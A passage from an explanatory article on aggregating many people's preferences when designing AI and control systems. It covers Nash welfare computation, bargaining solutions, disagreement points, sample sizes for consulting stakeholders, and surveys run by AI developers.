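2. Weight each stakeholder by 1 divided by their current gain.
3. Add up everyone's rewards with these weights, and find the best policy for this single combined reward.
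4. Calculate the new policy's *score*, the average ratio of people's new gains to their current ones, as in the test for the core. The current policy always scores 1, so stop if the new policy's score is close to 1.
5. Otherwise, mix some of the new policy into the current one and return to step 2.

The score also limits how much better any other policy could be. A geometric mean is never higher than the plain average of the same numbers, so if no policy scores above 1.006, no policy can have a geometric mean more than 0.6% higher than the current policy's.

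In the running example, suppose we start from B, with a disagreement point of 0 for everyone.

| Current policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.986 | 1.000 | **1.036** | 1.004 | 0.843 |
| 72% B, 28% C | **1.006** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.761 |

C has the highest score, so we mix it in. The best share is about 28%, which gives the four groups utilities of (6.72, 6.72, 4.56, 2.84) and raises the average logarithm from 1.799 to 1.804. A now has the highest score, 1.006, which guarantees that this lottery is within about 0.6% of the best possible geometric mean. The actual shortfall is about 0.01%. Mixing in 2.5% of A reduces the guaranteed maximum shortfall to 0.13%.

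Step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so existing software can solve it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses a neural network for this step and stops once the gap is small enough. In round k, it gives the new policy a share of 2/(k + 1), so the first round replaces the starting policy completely. Under Nash welfare, if the new policy gives someone no gain, that person's next weight becomes infinite. Searching for the best share, as in the example, avoids this.

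*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that, for smooth objectives, the error is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. If all gains are between 1 and 10, the standard worst-case bound guarantees an error of 1% after about 16,000 rounds, whether there are four people or a million. The error in the running example falls below 1% after two rounds, so it makes sense to rely on the measured gap rather than the bound.

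*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes a variant that recalculates the entire mixture and cuts the error by at least a fixed fraction in each round. This guarantee requires a strongly curved objective. Nash welfare meets this condition only if no two occupancy measures give everyone the same utilities.

### Nearly optimal is not nearly efficient for everyone

The exact maximum is efficient, but a policy close to it may not be. In the running example, a highest score of 1.006 still allows an improvement of up to 12% for the 5% group without making anyone else worse off, because 12% of 5% is 0.6%. For one person in a million, the same score allows a gain of up to 6,000 times their current utility. Ruling out any such improvement of more than 10% for an individual would require a highest score of at most 1.0000001.

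This matters less when people form large groups with the same interests. But if one person's needs are unlike anyone else's, a policy can achieve almost the maximum Nash welfare and still neglect that person needlessly.

### What each bargaining solution costs

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, proposed in 1975, looks at what share of their highest possible gain each stakeholder gets, and makes the lowest share as high as possible. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) recommends it for problems with many objectives because it gives a single solution without approximating a large frontier. But we first have to run a separate optimisation for each stakeholder to find their highest possible gain.

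| Criterion | Computation for n stakeholders | Best lottery in the example | Utilities of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One single-objective problem | A | (10, 4, 2, 1) |
| Nash welfare | One concave program, or a series of single-objective problems | 66.8% B, 29.7% C, 3.5% A | (6.8, 6.6, 4.5, 2.9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | n single-objective problems, then one linear program | 97.2% C, 2.8% A | (6.1, 5.9, 5.9, 4.9) |
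| Minimum | One linear program with n conditions | 83.3% C, 16.7% E | (5.5, 5.5, 6.3, 5.5) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires a separate optimisation for each person with different preferences. If each takes an hour, a million people require 114 years of computing time, although many computers could share the work. Maximising the minimum avoids these separate optimisations. However, several policies can tie for the highest minimum, so we may need a second optimisation to choose a Pareto-optimal one.

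For Nash welfare, updating the weights takes time proportional to n in each round. The single-objective problem that follows has the same number of states and actions however many people there are. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same six features, so is the combined reward, and a million people's utilities reduce to six coefficients before training begins. All of this takes far less computation than mapping a frontier whose size can grow exponentially with n.

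*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies a similar reduction to AI models. A model's parameters affect people's utilities in complicated ways, but if utilities are linear, a single vector summarises the model's effects on everyone. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities is then a linear problem over the set of achievable vectors.

Nash welfare already works on a large scale in communication networks, as Hall and colleagues point out, but sharing out data rates is simpler than choosing a chatbot's behaviour.

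### Training AI systems for several parties

In practice, developers have to learn people's utilities from their choices. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows why it matters to record who made each choice. Suppose half of a population values three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of answers appears tied if we pool everyone's comparisons, but Nash welfare picks the middle answer if we estimate each half's utilities separately.

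The method estimates a reward function for each party but assumes that all the functions depend on a few shared features, so data from one party improve the estimates for others. It then evaluates each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data and picks the policy with the highest Nash welfare.

The method was tested in a simulation with 24 parties in three equal clusters and three situations with nine possible actions each, which gives 729 policies. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. At every sample size shown, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's rewards separately did. It also did better than two methods that fitted one reward function to everyone, and more data didn't remove the difference, because no single reward function could represent all three clusters. Its policies also had higher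 average and minimum utility across parties than the policies from those two methods.

The simulation supports keeping parties' preferences separate, but it doesn't show that the optimisation scales, because it has only 729 policies and a computer can try them all. The theory also covers only policies that never randomise, and its guarantee of approximate efficiency weakens in proportion to the number of parties, much as in the calculation above.

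Comparisons also can't show where zero utility lies. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep the values positive. This constant cancels out of every comparison, but it can change the chosen policy. In the running example, adding 20 to every utility changes the single policy with the highest Nash welfare from B to A.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build similar weights into the training of neural networks. Their setting is a game in which several AI players each have their own policy, and all of them train towards one shared objective. The weight on each player's results is

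$$\frac{1}{(\nu+V_i)^{\alpha}},$$

where $V_i$ is the player's expected reward and ν is a small positive constant. Apart from the constant, this corresponds to a power mean with p = 1 − α, so a higher α puts more weight on whoever is doing worst.

The experiments used α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two games about shared resources. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the players leave enough of them. The new methods collected slightly more apples than versions that maximised the total, and divided them more equally. In CleanUp, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, the new methods collected hardly any more than those versions, and an older method based on Nash welfare seemed to do better.

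Training was often unstable when α was above 1. The objective then depends mostly on the worst-performing players, so training as a whole suffers if they stop improving. This is a practical argument against training neural networks with formulas that come close to taking the minimum, even when people prefer those formulas on ethical grounds.

### When the guarantees fail

The Nash problem is concave in occupancy measures but not in a neural network's parameters. Training can therefore stop at a policy that no small change to the parameters improves, even when a much better policy exists. Xu and colleagues prove only that an idealised version of their method approaches a point where no player can raise the shared objective by changing its own policy alone. Two players might still raise it by changing their policies at the same time.

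Frank–Wolfe avoids part of this problem because it mixes complete policies instead of averaging parameters. A system can run the mixture by picking one of the trained networks at random at the start of each run. But if training misses the best policy in step 3, the measured gap is too small. For example, if the policy it finds scores 1.006 but training is only guaranteed to reach 99% of the highest possible score, the gap could be as large as about 1.6%, not 0.6%.

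Stronger guarantees exist for systems whose behaviour follows a simple known structure. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) proves that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal mixture in such systems. The number of trial runs it needs grows with the inverse square of the error, not counting a separate error that depends on the set of policies considered. However, the proof assumes that the slope of the objective for each state and action depends only on how often that combination, or a limited number of others, occurs. Nash welfare doesn't fit this assumption, because a person's weight depends on their total utility across all situations.

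The program also uses only expected utility. In an example from Hall and colleagues, two people have to complete two tasks. A task costs 10 to someone who does it alone, or 8 to each person if they share it. Each person's expected total cost is 10 whether they take turns or toss a coin for each task. But with coin tosses, there is a 50% chance that one person does both tasks. To avoid this, a controller must track how much each person has already done. That is easy for two people, but with a million people the controller's state would have to include a million running totals.

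A controller that keeps revising its plans can also treat one household badly even when each plan spreads the burden. Hall and colleagues simulated a small electricity grid on which each household has a battery, and reduced the capacity of the line to three of the households. The controller planned several hours ahead, carried out only the first step, and then made a new plan. When it minimised the largest cost, its plans spread the burden across all households, but the household with the most demand behind the line ended up worse off than when the controller minimised total cost. A plan can include later steps that make up for a loss, but the next plan may drop them. Judging the policy over the whole run avoids this mistake.

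### Choosing the disagreement point

The best lottery also depends on the disagreement point. If the 5% group in the running example would get 1 instead of 0 without an agreement, the lottery picks C 51% of the time instead of 30%, and the group's utility rises from 2.9 to 3.5. The group therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do on its own. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this incentive among the unsolved problems of bargaining over an AI system.

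Game theory suggests starting negotiations from the best outcome that each person can guarantee whatever everyone else does. For a whole society, this means imagining, for each person, that everyone else is trying to make that person's life as bad as possible. Negotiations would then start from terrible outcomes, none of which is likely to happen.

A world without people is another possible starting point, but a single person who would prefer nobody to exist could then veto every policy, as Bob could in Cederborg's argument.

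One proposal tries to limit the power of such people by building the disagreement point from the bargaining outcomes of smaller groups. For a group of one, the outcome is whatever that person likes most. For a larger group, we leave out each member in turn and find the bargaining outcome for the others. Each person's disagreement value is the lowest utility they get in any of these outcomes, and the whole group then maximises Nash welfare relative to these values.

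Suppose n people want only to exist, and one more person wants as few people as possible to exist. Under this proposal, each of the n people exists with probability n/(n + 1). If n is a million, each has a 99.9999% chance of existing, so the hostile person has very little influence.

But the proposal requires a separate bargain for every possible subgroup, which is about a million bargains for 20 people and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for a million people. Computing one policy was supposed to avoid this kind of growth in the amount of computation. The proposal is feasible only for a few stakeholders, or for a few groups of identical people.

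For a grid controller, a forecast of what would happen under the existing system is a more practical reference point. But, as discussed earlier, whoever makes the forecast gains power over the result. Hall and colleagues add that the reference point may shift as outside conditions change, and that a controller may have too little information about distant outcomes to recalculate it.

### When people expect different futures

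So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch shows that when people disagree about them, a policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities can be worse for everyone than another policy.

In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 if the robot splits the cake. Fixed weights can't produce this policy, because the robot has to favour Alice after seeing red and Bob after seeing green.

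Critch proves that an efficient policy must evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply the person's weight by the probability they gave to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's after the robot sees red.

This could concentrate power quickly. Suppose one person forecasts a 60% chance of above-average electricity demand every day, while another forecasts 50%. If demand is above average on 60 of the next 100 days, the first person's weight grows to 7.5 times the second's. After 1,000 days at the same rate, it is more than 500 million times as large. Few people would accept losing almost all influence over a power grid because their forecasts were slightly worse.

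There is also a good argument against counting the cake bet as an improvement. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet gives the two people a combined utility of 30, while splitting the cake gives them 40. They both like the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. If we evaluate everyone's utility with one shared forecast, this problem disappears and the original program works again. But some people will think the forecast is wrong and that they could have had a better deal.

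Critch assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic if one side has seen evidence that the other hasn't. Sharing that evidence before choosing a policy would reduce the disagreement.

### Letting people see the alternatives

A direct method returns one policy, which is a drawback if people have to approve it. In Dalrymple's original plan, stakeholders vote on the solver's proposal. A member of the 5% group who sees only an expected utility of 2.9 can't tell how much higher it could have been or how much utility others would have lost as a result.

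The weights from the last round of Frank–Wolfe measure how much a small gain for each person counts. At the best lottery in the running example, one extra unit of utility for a member of the 5% group counts 2.4 times as much as one for a member of the 50% group. If a change gave each member of the smaller group 0.5 units more and each member of the larger group 0.1 units less, average utility would fall, but Nash welfare would rise by about 0.1%. Stakeholders can check this with simple arithmetic.

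For larger changes, we can adjust the weights and solve the problem again, starting from the previous answer.

| Weights | 50% group | 30% group | 15% group | 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 6.8 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Members of the 5% group count double | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Members of the 50% group count double | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Doubling the 5% group's weight raises its utility by almost half and lowers the 50% group's utility by about 5%. The 30% group loses about 10%, so it has more reason to object than the largest group. Computing a few such variations shows the most relevant trade-offs without mapping the frontier. A portfolio of policies for different power means would also give people alternatives to compare.

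A single AI model can also offer many trade-offs. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a language model to follow weights stated in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary kept shifting the mix of weights towards those on which the model was doing worst. Training took 8.95 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 101.94 hours for 11 separate models, one for each set of weights. The single model's trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness were at least as good as those of the separate models.

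The experiments covered only two or three objectives, and they produced an adjustable model rather than a policy that a population has agreed on. Someone still has to choose the weights. If an unrestricted adversary chose them instead, it would push training towards maximising the minimum, because it would put all the weight on whichever objective the policy did worst on. The model is therefore more useful for showing people what a change in weights would do than for making the decision.

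Negotiating a few settings may also be easier than negotiating a complete policy. *Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simulates 20 stakeholders who bargain over three numbers: how much disparity between groups to allow, how heavily to weight harm, and how much accuracy to give up. Its "Median-then-Nash" protocol first uses the stakeholders' median positions to narrow the range, then applies Nash bargaining.

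The protocol reached agreement in all 150 rounds, while a rule requiring unanimity never did. The stakeholders' total satisfaction was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. But Nash bargaining maximises a product rather than a sum, so a lower total doesn't by itself mean it failed. The simulation measured only satisfaction with the negotiated numbers, not how the resulting AI system would treat people.

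## Deciding how many stakeholders to consult

Every method described so far needs people's utilities or rankings, and nobody can collect these from a million people for each decision. A random sample is often enough. The required sample size depends on the criterion, and usually very little on the size of the population.

### Estimating average welfare

Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1 and we ask k randomly chosen people. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that a policy's sample average differs from its population average by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. With M candidate policies, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most M times as large. If we accept a risk of δ, we can set this limit equal to δ and solve for k:

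$$k = \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a million policies, an error of 0.02 and 99% confidence, the formula gives 19.11/0.0008, or about 23,900 people. Population size doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample works for a population of a million (2.4% of them) or a billion (0.0024%).

The policy with the highest sample average is then at most 0.04 worse than the best one, because we may have overestimated its average by 0.02 and underestimated the best policy's by 0.02. Halving the error requires four times as many people, but adding policies requires few more. For the controller with $2^{100}$ policies, about 93,300 people are enough. The same sample is also large enough for every lottery, since a lottery's error is an average of its policies' errors.

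These figures are conservative. In the running example, A's average is higher than B's (6.55 versus 6.30). A random sample of 100 people would wrongly put B ahead about 18% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 0.2% of the time.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle than the number of people. Asking 23,900 people about a million policies would take about 24 billion answers. In practice we have to ask each person a few dozen questions and infer their other answers, for example by estimating how much weight the person gives to a few features of a policy.

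### Criteria that favour the badly off

Nash welfare averages the logarithms of people's gains, which can vary much more than utilities between 0 and 1. If a quantity has a range of R instead of 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires R² times as many people for the same accuracy. The logarithms of gains between 1 and 10 have a range of 2.3, so estimating the geometric mean to within about 2% takes 126,700 people. If the smallest gain could be a thousandth of the largest, it takes 1.14 million.

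No sample is large enough without a floor on gains. One person in a million who gains nothing reduces Nash welfare to zero, and a sample of 23,900 misses that person 98% of the time. Adding a constant to everyone's gains creates a floor but can change which policy ranks first.

For ordered weighted averages, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest error in the estimated share of people below any level of utility. The limit is the same as Hoeffding's. If the highest rank weight is c times the average weight, the error in the score is at most c times this limit, so c² times as many people are enough for the same accuracy. The value of c is 2 for the standard Gini weights and 5 if only the worst-off 20% count.

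| Criterion | Sample that is certain to be large enough |
|---|---|
| Average | 23,900 |
| Gini weights | 95,600 |
| Nash welfare, gains between 1 and 10 | 126,700 |
| Average of the worst-off 20% | 597,000 |
| Nash welfare, gains between 0.001 and 1 | 1.14 million |
| Minimum | Nearly everyone |

All the rows assume a million policies and 99% confidence. The error is 0.02, or about 2% of the geometric mean for Nash welfare.

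The figure for the worst-off 20% is especially cautious. About one sampled person in five belongs to that group under any given policy, so the sample needs to grow by a factor closer to 5 than to 25. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026), which ARIA funded under the ASPAI project, describes a similar relationship for a developer who can send each request to a randomly chosen version of an AI system. Each stakeholder accepts or rejects the resulting mixture, and the developer wants as few rejections as possible. To get within a given percentage of the minimum, the developer needs a sample size roughly inversely proportional to the share of stakeholders who would reject even the best mixture.

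In their simulations with 500 people and three versions, much smaller samples worked well. When most people had clear-cut preferences, choosing the best mixture for 30 random people led an extra 6.8% of the population to reject the result, compared with the best possible mixture. The extra share fell to 1.7% with 120 people and 0.4% with 480. Their general formula gives no useful guarantee for samples of these sizes.

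The minimum is different because one person can determine it. If a policy is worth 0 to one person in a population of a million and 1 to everyone else, we have to ask 990,000 people for a 99% chance of finding that person. If there is only one such person in a population of a billion, we have to ask 990 million.

A slightly weaker criterion avoids this. If we sample about 18,400 people at random, we can be 99% confident that, for every one of a million policies, the sample includes someone from the 0.1% who fare worst under it. If a policy gives everyone in the sample at least 0.5, at most about 0.1% of the population gets less than 0.5. Whether it is acceptable to ignore 1,000 people in a million is a moral question, and a larger sample would only reduce the number.

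### Whether a sample's core carries over

A policy that no coalition in the sample blocks might still face many objections from the full population, which contains far more possible coalitions. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) show in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* that this risk is limited. In their setting, a planner chooses sites for, say, ten parks, and everyone uses the nearest one. Any tenth of the population can object if some other site would be closer to each of them than their nearest park.

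They prove that if nobody in a large enough random sample has grounds for such an objection, then only groups slightly larger than a tenth of the population can have grounds for one. For each combination of chosen parks and one alternative site, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the estimated share of people who would gain from the alternative. It then adds up the risks of a larger error over all combinations, instead of examining every coalition. The number of combinations doesn't depend on the size of the population.

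We can adapt this argument to the core as defined earlier. For each pair of policies, we need the share of people for whom one is at least t times as good as the other, at every t. A million policies form about $10^{12}$ ordered pairs, so the sample must be

$$k = \frac{\ln(2M^2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 41{,}200$$

for an error of two percentage points and 99% confidence. If a policy is in the sample's core, no coalition in the population can then block it, provided we treat each coalition as two percentage points smaller than it is. A coalition of 10% would need an alternative that is 12.5 times as good for every member instead of ten times. Coalitions below 2% lose their protection altogether. This calculation covers a list of single policies, not lotteries over them.

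Sampling also works for the proportional veto core. Chooi and colleagues draw policies and people at random, and each person in turn strikes out their least favourite remaining policy until one is left. With 99% probability, no coalition in the population can block that last policy if blocking requires an extra 5% of all policies. Their formula calls for about 53,500 policies and one fewer person, whatever the size of the population.

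They also prove that no method can work with far fewer people in the worst case, where two policies have almost equal support and only a large sample can show which has more. The main difficulty is again the number of questions, since the procedure takes up to 1.4 billion comparisons if people can only compare two policies at a time. The formula probably gives a far larger number than typical preferences require, because the method did well with 20 people and 20 statements in the experiments described earlier.

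### Choosing whom to ask

A random sample of 1,000 people has a $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Missing the group changes the estimated average by at most about 0.001, but if its members depend on ventilators, a policy chosen using that sample could kill them. We need to sample about 4,600 people for a 99% chance of including at least one member.

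*Simple random sampling* is the natural starting point because it requires no knowledge of who disagrees with whom. Teh and Goldberg show how choosing people by a fixed rule, such as always consulting the same large customers, can fail. Suppose the people a developer consults accept any mixture of versions 1 and 2, while everyone else accepts only one version, and it isn't the one the developer chooses. Everyone who wasn't consulted then rejects the result, although the other version would have satisfied everyone, and asking the same customers more questions wouldn't help.

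Consulting more people does not make up for failing to select them at random. If half of a population favours a policy, and its supporters are twice as likely as its opponents to answer a survey, the survey will show about 67% support whether 1,000 people answer or a million. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries. The participants were volunteers, and people who don't use Claude could not take part. Ordinary online recruitment has similar problems. In an update on its grant programme for democratic inputs to AI, OpenAI reported that some teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that most teams struggled to reach people with poor digital access.

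*Stratifying* means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. Matching each group's share of the sample to its share of the population prevents any group from being over- or underrepresented by chance. In the running example, one person from each group would be enough. Stratifying helps less in practice because members of real groups disagree with each other.

*Oversampling* gives small or badly affected groups a larger share of the sample. If we ask 250 people from each group in the running example, we include five times as many people from the 5% group as a proportional sample of 1,000 would. When we calculate the overall average, we must weight each group by its true size, or the 5% group would count for five times its share. If people disagree equally within every group, the weighted average is about as precise as one from a proportional sample of 685.

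Anthropic (2026) used a similar design for the first Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in the smallest ones, whereas a proportional sample would have included only about 90 people from Wyoming. After weighting, the margin of error was ±0.6 percentage points nationally, about what a simple random sample of 27,000 would give, but still ±9.1 points in Wyoming. The survey asked about hopes, fears and regulation, so it can't be used to score detailed policies.

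Oversampling is most useful when we know in advance who will do badly. A grid operator with a list of ventilator users could consult all of them. But the worst-off people may differ from policy to policy, and some may not be on any list.

*Model-based prediction* estimates the preferences of people who were not asked. It takes few resources and can fill in billions of missing answers, but individual predictions are often wrong. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested predictions based on criteria that about 1,000 people had written or rated for chatbot answers. When two answers had different predicted scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The predictions matched the crowd's average ordering of two answers about 75% of the time.

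Averages are easier to predict because individual errors partly cancel, unless the model is wrong about a whole group in the same way. Chooi and colleagues found that language models wrote much worse common-ground statements when the researchers hadn't adapted the models to the population.

Predictions are safer when combined with a random sample. We can average the predictions for the whole population, then add the average difference between real and predicted utilities in the sample. If no prediction is off by more than 0.25, these differences have a range of 0.5 instead of 1, so the calculation needs about 6,000 people instead of 23,900. The correction removes the error in the overall average, but predictions for a small group can still be badly wrong.

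### What developers have done

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged chatbot answers on subjects where values matter. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained each ranking.

OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

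OpenAI turned the answers into policy through analysis and internal review rather than a voting rule. An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought it closer to people's rankings. Separately, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and didn't ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views.

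The CoVal project combined answers from the same study more formally. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. For each prompt, Hitzig and colleagues kept up to four criteria with the highest average ratings that were compatible with each other. They acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The sample was also smaller than it looks, because only about 17 people judged each prompt. A random sample of 17 has a 42% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. A thousand participants may be enough to find general patterns across hundreds of prompts, but 17 are too few to show that minorities accept a rule about one sensitive subject.

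*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. They chose among four answers: two that expressed opposite values, a balanced one, and a language model's default.

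The researchers scored the two opposite answers 0 and 1 and the balanced one 0.5, then averaged each person's scores to place that person on scales such as traditional versus secular values. They used the 15,000 positions to compare people with AI models, not to combine them into one policy. People varied far more than the models did. The English answers of 21 language models covered a range of values that included only 41% of participants' positions.

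This is a problem for any consultation that uses AI-written options, because people can't choose an answer they never see. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included one expressing traditional values. Prompting a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.
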